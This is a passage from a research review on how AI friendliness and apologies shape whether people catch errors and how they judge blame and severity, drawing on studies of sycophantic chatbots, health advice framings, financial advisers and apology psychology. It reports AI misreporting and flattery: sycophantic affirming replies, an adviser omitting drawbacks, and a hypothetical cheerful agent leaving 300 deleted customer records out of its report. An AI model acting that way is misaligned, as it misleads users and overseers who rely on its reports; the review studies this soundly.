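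Those who read the affirming reply rated the narrator about two points higher on a seven-point scale of how much the narrator was in the right. They also rated the reply's quality about 9% higher, although it went against the human consensus. Cheng and colleagues report that the effects held across styles, so even a machine-like reply can mislead people if it tells them they did nothing wrong. If a study compares a warm, agreeable chatbot with a cool, critical one, some of the apparent effect of tone will probably be due to agreement. *The Decision to Verify* largely avoids this problem, because its chatbot answered each question before the participant gave an opinion.

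### Health advice from a colleague and from the government

The most dramatic figures on friendly wording and missed errors come from rural India. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, worked with 61 community health workers in Rajasthan who had never used a chatbot based on a language model. They showed the workers mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot gave health advice in one of four framings:

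- **Neutral.** The chatbot gave the advice with no source.
- **Peer statistics.** It said what share of health workers in the area did the same.
- **Peer story.** It told of a fellow health worker who had done it.
- **Health department.** It cited official guidelines in formal language.

Each worker judged four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow them. About half of the advice was wrong. Two of the questions had a clear answer in the workers' training, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine. The other two were contested, meaning the official answer was hard to carry out. In one, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected.

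The published percentages correspond to these numbers of workers who said they would follow the advice:

| Framing | Clear question, right advice | Clear question, wrong advice | Contested question, right advice | Contested question, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Peer statistics | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
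| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

On the clear questions, workers accepted 90% of the wrong advice in the peer story and 9.1% of the wrong advice from the health department. On the contested questions, they accepted 100% and 7.1%. The groups are tiny (9.1% is one acceptance out of 11), but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

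The pattern also differs from the one in *The Decision to Verify*. Workers accepted the health department's correct advice about as often as anyone else's, but rejected nearly all of its incorrect advice. They were therefore better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, not just less willing to agree.

The difference between the results for the peer story and the health department doesn't establish that a warm voice makes errors harder to notice, because the framing and the warmth varied together. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the peer story's tone as warm and conversational, and the health department's as formal and directive. The other two framings help separate the two influences, since neither had a warm tone. Workers still accepted more than half of the wrong advice in both, so a lack of warmth can't be what made them so careful with the health department. On the contested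 questions, they accepted 80% of the wrong advice that came with peer statistics, which suggests that hearing what colleagues do can be persuasive without any warmth.

The wrong advice also sometimes differed in what it claimed. In the example about the mother, the health department version stated that official guidelines told workers not to insist if the family refused, which a worker trained on those guidelines could recognise as false. In the peer story, a colleague had stopped counselling a family that resisted, which may well have been true. The story set a bad example, but it contained no false statement about the rules for the worker to catch.

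The workers did give tone some role in their own explanations. One said of the peer story that when the chatbot "confirmed it in a friendly way, I didn't stop to think". Another said of the health department's advice that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". If these accounts are accurate, official wording might help reviewers catch errors simply because it is unfamiliar, in which case the benefit could fade as they get used to it.

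Before judging any advice, the workers had compared the four chatbots in pairs and said which they preferred. They liked the peer-story chatbot best, and its errors were the ones they later caught least often. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the health department's chatbot won 11.

### Drawbacks that never come up

Some errors are hard to notice because they are omissions. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had people play investors with set preferences, such as steady income or high growth. Each participant discussed four stocks with an extroverted AI adviser and four with a conscientious one, then ranked each set from most to least attractive. An expert had already ranked the stocks by how well they suited each investor.

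The researchers measured how closely the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.12 after participants talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Yet the 31 participants with usable data were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale, p = .005).

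Researchers sometimes cite this study as evidence that people trust a friendly adviser more even when its advice is worse. Yazan and colleagues do so, for instance. The results are weaker than that on both counts:

- **Worse advice.** Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two advisers' scores. A ranking of only four stocks is also very noisy. If everyone had ranked the stocks at random, two averages from groups of this size would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.
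- **More trust.** Emotional trust was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded fairly well (p = .034). In the full sample it was not (p = .600). Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly either (p = .179).

Participants did, however, rate the extroverted adviser about as competent and useful as the other one, although it tended to dwell on a stock's strengths and leave out serious drawbacks. Because the two advisers gave different information, the study can't isolate the effect of tone. The extroverted adviser also sounded more certain, and Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording can itself lead readers to miss errors.

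The study is still a useful warning about matched pairs. A developer who asks a model to be more cheerful may get one that leaves out bad news. In the deletion example, a cheerful agent might write only that the test accounts are gone and leave out the 300 customer records. A careful experiment on tone has to remove that difference in content, but users of the real product will still be exposed to it.

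### When warmth has no effect or the opposite one

The best evidence against a general effect of warmth comes from the same group that found the effect on wrong answers. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, discussed it with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. All the assistants used the same arguments, but the warm one opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis.

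Warmth had no detectable effect on the decisions (p = .607) or on trust in the assistant. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The warm assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale (p = .031), the opposite of what a halo effect would predict.

That figure applies to an assistant that gave everyone the same explanations. When the assistant instead drew on each person's job or hobbies to explain the arguments, the published estimates imply that warmth made it about 4 points more persuasive. The effect of a friendly tone therefore seems to depend on whether the explanations are personalized. The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they tested neither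 idea. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the drop in persuasion was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for readability and length.

This experiment shows that adding praise and emojis to an answer doesn't reliably make people accept it. It doesn't contradict the earlier experiment outright, though. The budget question had no right answer, so participants couldn't miss an error, and they had no personal stake in an imaginary city.

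One reason may be that ordinary chatbots are already friendly. On seven-point scales, people rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 in the first experiment and 4.49 in the second, both above the midpoint. The experiments therefore compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, and the difference between a curt answer and a pleasant one could be larger.

Too much warmth may also reduce people's trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged AI replies with five levels of support for users in personal and workplace conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a partly similar result for everyday discussions. Participants trusted an ordinary assistant more than a deliberately objective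 one (average ratings of 4.26 and 3.73) and more than two sycophantic versions. These results are ratings of approval and don't show whether people caught more errors at one level than another. But if trust rises and then falls as replies get more supportive, an experiment that compares only two levels could show that support raises trust, lowers it or has no effect, depending on the levels chosen.

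### Noticing errors without being told

In most of these experiments, nobody told participants which answers were wrong. Ordinary users and raters are often not told either, and Jones and colleagues found that people who are not told learn little from an assistant's mistakes.

In the second experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer to four questions in a row with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. It then argued against each participant's original answer to a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. It persuaded 90% of participants when it had been right on the first four questions and 89% when it had been wrong.

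In the third experiment, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had received no feedback, it still persuaded 48% of those it had misled four times and 38% of those it had helped, a difference that was not significant. Among those who learned the right answer after each question, it persuaded 21% of the participants it had misled and 67% of those it had helped.

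These experiments didn't vary tone, so they can't show that friendliness caused the overreliance. In the third experiment, a one-line message naming the supposedly correct option persuaded 17% of the participants who saw only that message, while a conversation persuaded 42%. Conversations also contain arguments, which may account for most of the difference.

Prior knowledge partly protected people from wrong advice. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimated that AI advisors would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer but were 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

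Some participants also seem to have noticed more than their choices showed. In the second experiment, people rated how often the assistant was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the assistant that was always wrong and 3.0 for the one that was always right, even though each had just persuaded about nine people in ten. At least some of those people probably suspected that the assistant made mistakes but accepted its last answer anyway, which an experiment that counts only accepted answers would not detect.

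## How apologies change blame and perceived severity

A reader who notices an error judges how bad it was and whose fault it was. Psychologists, lawyers and marketing researchers have tested how apologies affect such judgments, mostly with people who already knew what had gone wrong. *Apologies and Law* (Robbennolt, 2024) reports that an apology, or the lack of one, affects how people assign responsibility and blame, whether they settle a claim and how they punish a crime.

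### Cause, control and recurrence

Attribution theory, which Fritz Heider began in the 1950s and Bernard Weiner later applied to success and failure, describes how people explain events. After a failure, people first look for the cause in the person or the circumstances. They then consider whether the person could have controlled that cause, and whether it is stable, meaning likely to operate again. They assign blame if the cause lay in the person and was controllable. If the cause is stable, they expect the failure to recur, whether or not they blame anyone.

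In the deletion example, the agent's own filter caused the error, and the agent could have checked it first. If it always writes filters that way, it will probably delete the wrong records again. If a fault in the company's database had returned the wrong accounts instead, the same 300 records would be gone, but the agent would deserve less blame, and a reviewer would expect the error not to happen again once engineers had fixed the fault.

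An apology can affect each of these judgments:

- **Cause.** "It was my fault" tells people that the cause lay in the speaker. If they had been unsure, this will probably increase blame.
- **Control.** Remorse suggests that the speaker did not mean to do it. An explanation can have the opposite effect, by showing how easily the speaker could have avoided the error.
- **Recurrence.** Remorse and a promise to change both suggest that the speaker will take more care.

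*The effects of post-transgression remorse on perceived aggression* (Schwartz, Kane and colleagues, 1978) tested remorse with a story about two boys who used a rope to trip a little girl. One of the boys then expressed either remorse or pleasure. When he expressed remorse, participants thought he had acted less intentionally, was less likely to do it again and deserved a lighter punishment. Because the experiment compared remorse only with pleasure, it doesn't show how much remorse helps relative to saying nothing.

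Participants thought the other boy, who never spoke, was more aggressive when his companion was remorseful than when his companion was pleased. Raters who compare AI outputs side by side might react similarly. A neutral report of a deletion could seem callous next to an apologetic one, even if it would seem acceptable by itself.

Darby and Schlenker (1989), in *Children's reactions to transgressions*, had children judge a child who had damaged someone else's property. The children were more likely to think the damage was unintentional if the offender was remorseful, and also if the offender had a good reputation. A well-liked AI model's errors might likewise seem unintentional even before it apologises.

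### When an apology confirms the fault

An apology admits guilt as well as expressing regret, so it can do more harm than good. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested when this happens. They had 200 business students play a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's references had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. The references said she didn't know the tax rules well enough in one version, and that she had done it on purpose in the other.

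The applicant either apologised or denied the accusation. When she apologised, she accepted responsibility and promised that it would not happen again. When she denied it, she blamed office politics. The students then rated her on seven-point scales:

| Accusation | Her response | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
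| Poor knowledge | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

When a job candidate was accused of poor knowledge, an apology made her seem more honest than a denial did, but hardly more competent. It also made students slightly more willing to hire her, although with about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. When she was accused of deliberate underreporting, an apology made her seem much less honest and clearly reduced the students' willingness to hire her.

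Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Someone who hits one home run still seems like a good hitter after striking out, because a poor hitter couldn't have hit the home run. People therefore tend to treat one admitted lapse in skill as an exception and believe a promise to do better. But they assume that only a dishonest person would embezzle money, so they see someone who admits to even one theft as an embezzler.

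The main experiment had no version in which the applicant stayed silent. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated her right after the accusation, before she had responded. Their willingness to hire her averaged 3.26 when she was accused of poor knowledge and 2.00 when she was accused of deliberate cheating. Comparing separate groups is imprecise, but both responses seem to have helped her, including the apology for cheating.

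The students in the main experiment did not know whether the accusation was true. A reviewer with access to an AI agent's logs often does. The closer comparison is therefore Kim and colleagues' second experiment, in which 444 students also read the result of an official investigation. When it found the applicant guilty, their willingness to hire her was as follows:

| Accusation | She had apologised | She had denied it |
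|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate | 4.07 | 2.82 |

For both accusations, once students knew she was guilty, they were more willing to hire her if she had apologised than if she had falsely denied it. In the deliberate case, however, they rated her integrity about equally low whether she had apologised (2.63) or denied it (2.72). An apology can therefore lead to a better outcome for offenders without making them seem more honest, much as the smiling student received a milder penalty without seeming less guilty.

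Apologies do not always repair trust better than denials when the evidence of guilt is strong. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) found that denial worked better for a company accused of corruption. The offender was a company rather than a job applicant, and corruption is a plain failure of integrity. Fuoli et al. also note that later experiments on trust between people have replicated the basic finding that apology works better for failures of competence and denial for failures of integrity.

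If people judge AI agents in the same way, expressing remorse should help an agent that deleted records through a careless filter more than one that knowingly ignored an instruction. That assumption is quite uncertain, since *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) found that an artificial agent's apology restored trust among civilians but not among soldiers. Kim and colleagues also studied trust and did not ask how much damage the incorrect tax return had done.

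### Sympathy and fault in legal disputes

Lawyers have often advised clients not to apologise, because a court might treat the apology as an admission. Some US states have changed their rules of evidence in response. In 1986, Massachusetts became the first to stop plaintiffs from using expressions of sympathy made after an accident as evidence of liability. Its law clearly covers "I am sorry that you are hurt", but not "I am sorry that I hurt you".

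*Apologies and Settlement Levers* (Robbennolt, 2006) found that apologies can make injured people more open to settling by changing how they see the situation and the offender. Two earlier experiments show that the effect depends on what the apology contains. In the first, university staff imagined that a neighbour on a bicycle had hit them and broken their arm badly enough to require surgery. The neighbour had been riding fast and reaching for a water bottle, and later offered to pay their out-of-pocket costs.

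Some participants received no apology. Others read that the neighbour had expressed sympathy, with the words "I am so sorry that you were hurt", or had expressed sympathy and also said that the accident was "all my fault". The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people, and the ratings are on five-point scales:

| | No apology | Sympathy only | Sympathy and fault |
|---|---|---|---|
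| Would accept the offer | 11 of 21 (52%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| Would reject it | 9 of 21 (43%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 of 21 (5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| How responsible the rider was | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.50 |
| How bad the rider's conduct was | 4.05 | 3.85 | 3.10 |
| How careful the rider would be in future | 3.50 | 3.30 | 4.18 |

People held the rider equally responsible with or without an admission of fault, because the rider was obviously to blame. But the admission made the rider's conduct seem less bad and a repeat seem less likely. People also felt that the same sum of money better made up for their injury (3.55, compared with 2.52 without an apology). Sympathy alone produced none of these improvements.

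The groups were small, and the effect on settlement did not recur in the second experiment. Its 361 participants read about either the broken arm or a slight concussion, and about a rider who was either clearly or less clearly at fault. They again thought better of the rider when the rider accepted fault, but no form of apology significantly changed whether they would settle, whereas the severity of the injury did.

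In the second experiment, when the injury was severe, people held the rider more responsible if the rider had offered sympathy without admitting fault than if the rider had not apologised. When the rider was clearly at fault, sympathy alone made people expect the rider to be less careful in future. But when the injury was minor or the fault was less clear, people thought sympathy was a more adequate response than no apology.

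Many standard phrases in customer service express sympathy without admitting fault, such as "I'm sorry for any frustration this has caused." The contrite report in the deletion example also includes an admission that the agent's own filter caused the loss. Researchers who test "an apology" without distinguishing these two kinds could therefore get conflicting results. Taking responsibility also seems to matter most to how people judge an apology overall. Ohio State University's *The 6 Elements of an Effective Apology, According to Science* reports that it was the most important of the six components Lewicki and colleagues tested.

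Some participants in the bicycle experiments learned that the law prevented anyone from using the rider's apology in court, and that the rider knew this. Others learned that a court could use it. Participants understood the difference, and thought the riskier apology was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. But they rated both apologies as equally sincere, and their opinions of the rider did not differ. A language model risks nothing by apologizing, and these results suggest that this alone might not stop readers from responding to its apology.

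People may also demand less money from someone who apologises. The Illinois News Bureau reports that Robbennolt surveyed more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury case. It says apologies generally reduced how much money they asked for, and apologies that accepted fault had more effect than sympathy alone. People who asked for less were being more lenient, but they may have thought the injuries were just as serious.

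### Apologies for medical errors

Patients are closer to the position of someone reading an AI agent's report, because they may learn of an error only from whoever made it. *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors* (Mazor, Simon and colleagues, 2004) reports on a questionnaire sent to 1,500 randomly chosen adults in a New England health plan, 66% of whom responded. Each respondent read about a medical error and a conversation in which the doctor either disclosed the error fully and apologised or did not disclose it.

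With full disclosure, people were more satisfied, more trusting and less upset, and said they were less likely to change doctors. But disclosure made people less likely to say they would seek legal advice in only one case, in which a doctor had missed an allergy and the patient suffered serious consequences. In the other cases, many people said they would seek legal advice even after full disclosure. People were also more likely to say they would seek it when the error was life-threatening.

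The study cannot show how much the apology contributed, because it came together with disclosure, which patients value for its own sake. Almost all respondents (99%) wanted to know about errors. Most (83%) favoured compensation if the error had hurt the patient, but only 13% did if it had not. Respondents could evidently separate an error from its consequences, at least when they were asked about them separately.

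In another experiment on medical errors, neither a positive relationship with the doctor before the error nor an offer to waive the costs significantly changed how patients responded. The researchers considered both results uncertain.

### What firms do after a failure

Service recovery is a company's response to a failure. According to *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026), it can include apologies, compensation, explanations and humour. Researchers usually measure whether the customer is satisfied, forgives the company or remains loyal, for example by buying from it again. They also measure three kinds of perceived fairness. If a hotel damages a guest's suitcase, the guest can judge whether the payment was fair, whether the hotel handled the complaint quickly and openly, and whether the staff were respectful and sincere.

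An apology mainly affects how fairly customers feel the staff treated them, while compensation directly reduces their loss. Customers' satisfaction or forgiveness doesn't show how serious they think the damage was. A guest may forgive a polite hotel and book again but still consider the ruin of an expensive suitcase serious. Averaging the effects of apologies across studies of satisfaction and forgiveness would therefore measure their effect on goodwill, not on perceived severity.

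Apologies can influence what customers do even when the fault is minor. In one email campaign to win back customers, about 38% of recipients opened a message apologising for something trivial, while 29% opened one announcing good news. The apology also brought in more revenue (€629 versus €277). An apology may attract attention because it suggests that something has gone wrong. If so, putting one at the top of an AI agent's report might help a hurried reader notice the error.

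Managers resemble raters more than customers do, because judging their staff's mistakes is part of their job. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Wood and Mitchell in which nursing supervisors said they would be less likely to discipline a nurse who apologised for a failure. The evidence was mixed on whether they also expected fewer failures from that nurse. If they did not, the apology made them more lenient without making the nurse seem any safer.

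### Does the harm look smaller after an apology?

In most apology experiments, the researchers choose how severe the harm is and then measure how well an apology works. Apologies generally work less well after severe harm. Bennett and Earwaker (1994), in *Victims' Responses to Apologies*, had people in Scotland imagine being the victims of an offence. Participants were more likely to reject an apology after severe damage than after minor damage, and the apology reduced their anger less.

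Severe harm may instead call for a fuller apology. In a German experiment reported in *Apologies*, Kirchhoff, Wagner and Strack found that apologies with more components increased forgiveness, especially after more severe offences, by reducing anger. The two findings are compatible if a brief "sorry" is enough for a small offence but seems inadequate for a large one. If the same holds for AI errors, a short apology would affect the grades of minor errors most.

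These experiments show how severity limits an apology's effect, but not whether an apology changes perceived severity. Sometimes the order of the questions makes it impossible to tell. In the first experiment of *Is a Chatbot More Effective?*, for example, participants rated their losses before they saw how the hotel responded to their complaint. That order makes sense for checking that the losses seemed real, but the response could not have affected the ratings.

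In theory, an apology could raise or lower perceived severity. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a theoretical paper on political hostility, argues that people judge the severity of an offence quickly but can later reconsider whether it was really that bad. An apology that calmed them down could prompt them to reconsider. But Harland and colleagues point out that an apology also shows what harm the offender thinks they have caused. A distraught report could therefore raise severity ratings.

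Doctors' apologies may also make an error seem more serious. *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (2025) analysed 49 simulated conversations in which medical teams told patients about errors. The teams apologised 154 times but opened with an apology in only five conversations. The researchers suggest that an opening apology may alert the patient that the subject is serious. They did not test whether it made patients judge the error as more severe.

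The bicycle experiments test this more directly, because participants rated the severity of their injuries after reading the apology. In the first experiment, the apology had no significant effect on these ratings. But with about 21 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, almost 0.9 standard deviations.

In the larger second experiment, people who received only sympathy rated their injuries more severe than people who received no apology did (p = .014 for the overall effect of apology). There was no such difference for apologies that also accepted fault. The test statistics imply that the apology explained about 3% of the variation in these ratings, after allowing for the other factors the researchers varied. The difference between a broken arm and a slight concussion explained about 36%, so the ratings depended much more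 on the injury than on the apology.

It is not clear why sympathy alone made the injuries seem worse. If it did so by signalling that they were serious, an apology that contained the same sympathy and also accepted fault should have had the same effect. Perhaps people resented the rider for avoiding responsibility and therefore judged the injuries more severe. The finding could also be due to chance, because the researchers measured many other judgments, so it needs replication.

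*When Saying Sorry May Not Help* found that apologizing for a social rejection made no measurable difference to how hurt people thought the rejected person felt. In the study, 426 people read about someone called Taylor being rejected with or without an apology. They estimated Taylor's hurt feelings at 5.20 with the apology and 5.21 without it, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about a quarter of a point. The apology did make the rejection seem less sincere, and people felt obliged to say they forgave it but didn't feel more forgiving.

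In these direct tests, perceived harm stayed the same or rose after an apology. But there are only a few such tests, and none involved a technical error whose extent the reader had to estimate. People in the bicycle experiments knew they had a broken arm. Tone may have more influence on a reader who has to guess whether a backup exists.

Apologies can also reduce some kinds of harm, in which case a lower severity rating would be correct. In the first bicycle experiment, people expected the accident to do less damage to their relationship with the neighbour when the rider accepted fault (2.00) than when there was no apology (3.29). They may well have been right, because an apology can help mend a relationship. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* distinguishes practical losses, such as money or time, from symbolic ones, such as respect. An apology might repair part of the symbolic loss if a chatbot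 insults a user.

The wording of the question also matters, because people often use "serious" for both harm and wrongdoing. Bisel and Messersmith, in *Organizational and Supervisory Apology Effectiveness*, found that people thought the same offence more egregious when an organisation committed it than when a friend did. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* defines severity as how wrong an act seems, though it adds that this depends closely on the harm. If a rater answers "How serious was this error?" with wrongness in mind, an apology could lower the score by making the agent's conduct seem more forgivable, even if the rater's estimate of the damage stayed the same.

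## Friendliness and apologies from chatbots and robots that have failed

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people about chatbots. About two-thirds wrote that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness, but the same people still cared how a chatbot apologised. In experiments with chatbots, voice assistants and robots, a failed system's manner has changed how much people like it, trust it and want to use it again, sometimes for the worse. The experiments provide much less evidence about how bad people thought the failure was.

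### Three apologies for one mistake

Ashktorab and colleagues' participants read chats in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot in a mistake. In one chat, it suggested nursing or teaching as a career, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another it cited a paper that did not exist, and in the third it gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants then saw two apologies and chose the one they preferred. The apologies were of three kinds:

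- **Rote.** The chatbot said "I'm sorry" and gave the correction.
- **Explanatory.** It said "I'm sorry" and gave a cause, such as a time zone it had not taken into account.
- **Empathic.** It said "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected Alice, for example by causing confusion and inconvenience.

Every apology for a given mistake ended with the same correction, and Alice thanked the chatbot whichever apology the participant chose. But the empathic apologies differed from the rote ones in content as well as tone. The one for the invented citation mentioned wasted time and doubts about academic honesty, so participants may have chosen it because it acknowledged the harm rather than for its sympathy.

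| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three pairs |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. But 12% of those who rejected one thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame. This was a particular problem in the bias chat, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. After inventing a citation, the chatbot said it made mistakes because it generated responses without checking them, which gave Alice a good reason to expect another mistake.

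These choices show which message people would rather receive, but not how serious they thought the mistake was.

### A severity scale that measures anger

Ashktorab and colleagues also report a "severity" score for each mistake, based on how strongly participants agreed that they would be angry if a chatbot made it and that they would not use the chatbot again. On a seven-point scale, the scores averaged 3.69 for the invented citation, 3.43 for the wrong time and 3.27 for the biased suggestion. These differences were not statistically significant.

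The scores can't show whether an apology changed perceived severity. Each participant compared all three styles of apology for every mistake, and the researchers report the scores by type of mistake, so no score can be linked to a particular style. The scale also measures people's reactions to a mistake rather than their estimate of its harm. A user might be angry about a trivial error because it was the fifth that day, or keep using a chatbot after a serious error because there was no good alternative.

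*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) distinguishes functional severity, which is how badly a failure affects the robot's functioning, from social severity, which is how badly it affects people's willingness to accept the robot's services in future. The scale of anger and refusal comes closer to social severity. Neither is the same as harm to the user. An agent that deletes 300 customer records may still work perfectly, and a company with no time to replace it may keep using it, even though the records are lost.

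In a third question, the researchers asked participants whether they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly the next time. They analysed the answers separately because these did not fit well with the answers to the other two questions. The result was also different, which a single combined score would have hidden. People were more willing to trust the chatbot after it gave a wrong time than after it made a biased suggestion or invented a citation.

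Participants also disagreed about how serious the same mistake was. In their written comments on the biased suggestion, 40% described it as minor and 19% as major. One wrote that Alice seemed "overly sensitive", while another called the suggestion blatant sexism. Because their judgments varied so much, an experiment would need many participants to detect a small effect of tone on perceived severity.

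### Serious and joking apologies

A cheerful manner can make an apology less effective. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), 37 people shopped online with five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood a word with two meanings, such as "bow" (for hair or for archery), then found the right item on its second try.

One of the five assistants said only "Let's try that again". The other four apologised, either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or put it on the engineering team. The joking assistant that took the blame said that English was not natural for agents and that "we understand ones and zeros better". The joking assistant that blamed the engineers added that it sometimes didn't know what they were doing behind its back.

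Participants most liked the assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame. Its likeability averaged 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the joking assistant that took the blame and 3.81 for the one that did not apologise. Participants also thought it more intelligent than the other three assistants that apologised.

Both assistants that took the blame said "I confused the items", but participants agreed less that the joking one had acknowledged the mistake as its own (3.81, compared with 4.57 for the serious one). If readers of AI error reports react the same way, a lighthearted tone could make an agent seem to avoid responsibility even when it plainly states what it did.

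The best apology made the assistant significantly more likeable than no apology did, but the researchers report no significant advantage in satisfaction, perceived intelligence or willingness to use the assistant again. People were less willing to use the assistant that apologised by seriously blaming its engineers (3.24) than the one that didn't apologise (3.81).

The sample was small and young, with an average age of about 22. Each participant used all five assistants, which probably made the differences in manner more obvious than they would be to someone using only one. The jokes may not have been very good, and participants might have responded better to praise or an offer of help.

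### When the chatbot still cannot help

In both experiments, the system had fixed its mistake by the time people judged it. Customer-service chatbots often fail without correcting the problem. When researchers typed random letters into 74 company, university and government chatbots that accepted free text, 34 asked the user to rephrase and 12 appealed for understanding. Most of the others gave a short error message.

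The same researchers compared these responses in three experiments. In the first, 178 people imagined asking an electronics shop's chatbot three questions about a camera. The chatbot answered two and did not understand the third. It then asked for patience with its limited abilities, asked the user to put the question in simpler words, or said only that it was sorry and had not understood. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged 2.60 for the appeal for patience, 2.93 for the request to rephrase and 1.79 for the short apology. The difference between the two longer messages was not significant.

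Of the two longer messages, the appeal for patience made the chatbot seem warmer but no more competent, while the request to rephrase made it seem more competent and somewhat warmer. Perceived competence was more strongly related to satisfaction than perceived warmth was, which fits the earlier evidence that warmth has no special influence on people's judgments. The short message also contained the word "sorry", so the experiment doesn't show how apologising compares with not apologising.

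In the second experiment, 237 people imagined booking a restaurant table through a chatbot that failed once, then either made the booking or failed again. After a second failure, the appeal for patience still made the chatbot seem warmer, but the request to rephrase no longer made it seem more competent, perhaps because someone who has rephrased a request without success has reason to doubt the advice.

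The figures only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the choice of message stops mattering once the chatbot succeeds. The estimated effect of the appeal on satisfaction, through warmth, was 0.15 after a second failure and 0.11 after a success. These estimates are almost the same, although the first was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance. The serious apology in Mahmood and colleagues' experiment also made an assistant more likeable after it had found the right item. Solving the problem may therefore weaken the effect of a message without removing it.

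The third experiment comes closest to testing blame. Its 249 participants read about a pizza order that failed because the chatbot could not process the delivery address. In one version the user had typed only "to my home", and in the other a proper street address that the chatbot should have found. People held the chatbot more responsible in the second version (4.69 versus 3.56, on a scale where 1 meant the user was responsible and 7 meant the chatbot was). But the researchers used this question only to check that people had understood whose fault the failure was, and did not report whether the appeal for patience changed the answers.

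### Friendly conversation after a failed order

A friendlier style throughout the conversation can have a larger effect. In an online experiment in China, 141 people read about a pair of shoes that arrived late, were of poor quality and were complicated to return. They then saw a conversation with the shop's chatbot. One chatbot was formal and kept to the task, while the other also made small talk and tried to be supportive. Neither clearly solved the problem.

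| Rating, out of 5 | Task-focused chatbot | Sociable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation | 2.88 | 3.80 |
| Trust in the chatbot | 3.27 | 4.04 |
| Intention to buy again, return or recommend | 2.84 | 3.82 |

Satisfaction differed by about one standard deviation, which is very large for a change of style. The statistical analysis linked this difference to how warm the chatbot seemed and found no clear link through how competent it seemed.

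These results fit a halo effect, especially since some of the trust questions were about ability, such as whether the chatbot had the skills to deliver the service. But participants saw screenshots of a conversation presented as someone else's, and a customer who is actually waiting for a refund may have less patience for small talk. The researchers also suggest that a sociable style could seem insincere in some situations.

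They also report that the sociable style helped most when the chatbot had fallen furthest short of people's expectations. That finding is hard to interpret because they calculated disappointment partly from ratings people gave after the conversation. The chatbot's style could have changed those ratings, so the experiment can't cleanly separate people who were disappointed from people who disliked the style.

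### Humanlike chatbots and angry customers

*Blame the Bot*, by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that a more personal chatbot can backfire. The researchers began with 461,689 conversations between a mobile phone company's customers and its chatbot, a cartoon young woman with a name and a page about her likes and dislikes. Customers had rated 34,639 of these. The researchers counted how often each customer used the chatbot's name, as a sign of treating it like a person, and how many angry words the customer typed.

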